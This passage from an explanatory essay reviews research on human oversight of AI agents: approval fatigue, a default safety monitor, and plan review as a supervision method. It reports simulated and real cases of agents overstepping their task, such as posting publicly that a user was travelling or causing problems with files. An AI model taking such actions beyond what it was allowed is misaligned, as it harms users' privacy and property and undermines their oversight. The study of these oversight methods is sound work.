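The decline fits the argument that people approve out of habit, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Habit can't fully explain the approvals, because more than 80% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They had no project of their own at risk in the test environment, and many may not have understood the command. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the monitor the default, so an independent replication would be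 valuable.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

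In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. They were selective, as 88% let the assistant phone the airport unasked, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

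Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most had set their rules to "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. If the number of prompts were the main problem, this group should have done better. Perhaps they felt that the rules already protected them, but Yan didn't test this.

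The two experiments aren't directly comparable. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, unwanted actions were common, and the session lasted about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones, which is closer to real work. Together, the experiments suggest that people can make sensible decisions when a prompt states the consequences and bad requests aren't too rare, and that showing fewer prompts isn't enough.

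Several developers are moving towards asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives such as reviewing an agent's plan before it starts and flagging actions that can't be reversed. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of individual approval prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, not safety, but they show that people read the plans.

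For the shop, this means sending staff only the refunds its code can't settle, such as the request from the buyer who was in hospital when the 30 days ran out. The prompt should show the order, the amount, the rule the refund would break and the customer's evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking how approval rates change as reviewers tire, rotating them between tasks, and not giving the job to anyone who benefits from an approval. The shop could also repeat Anthropic's experiment on a small scale by occasionally adding invalid test refunds to the queue, which pay nothing if approved, and counting how many its staff refuse.
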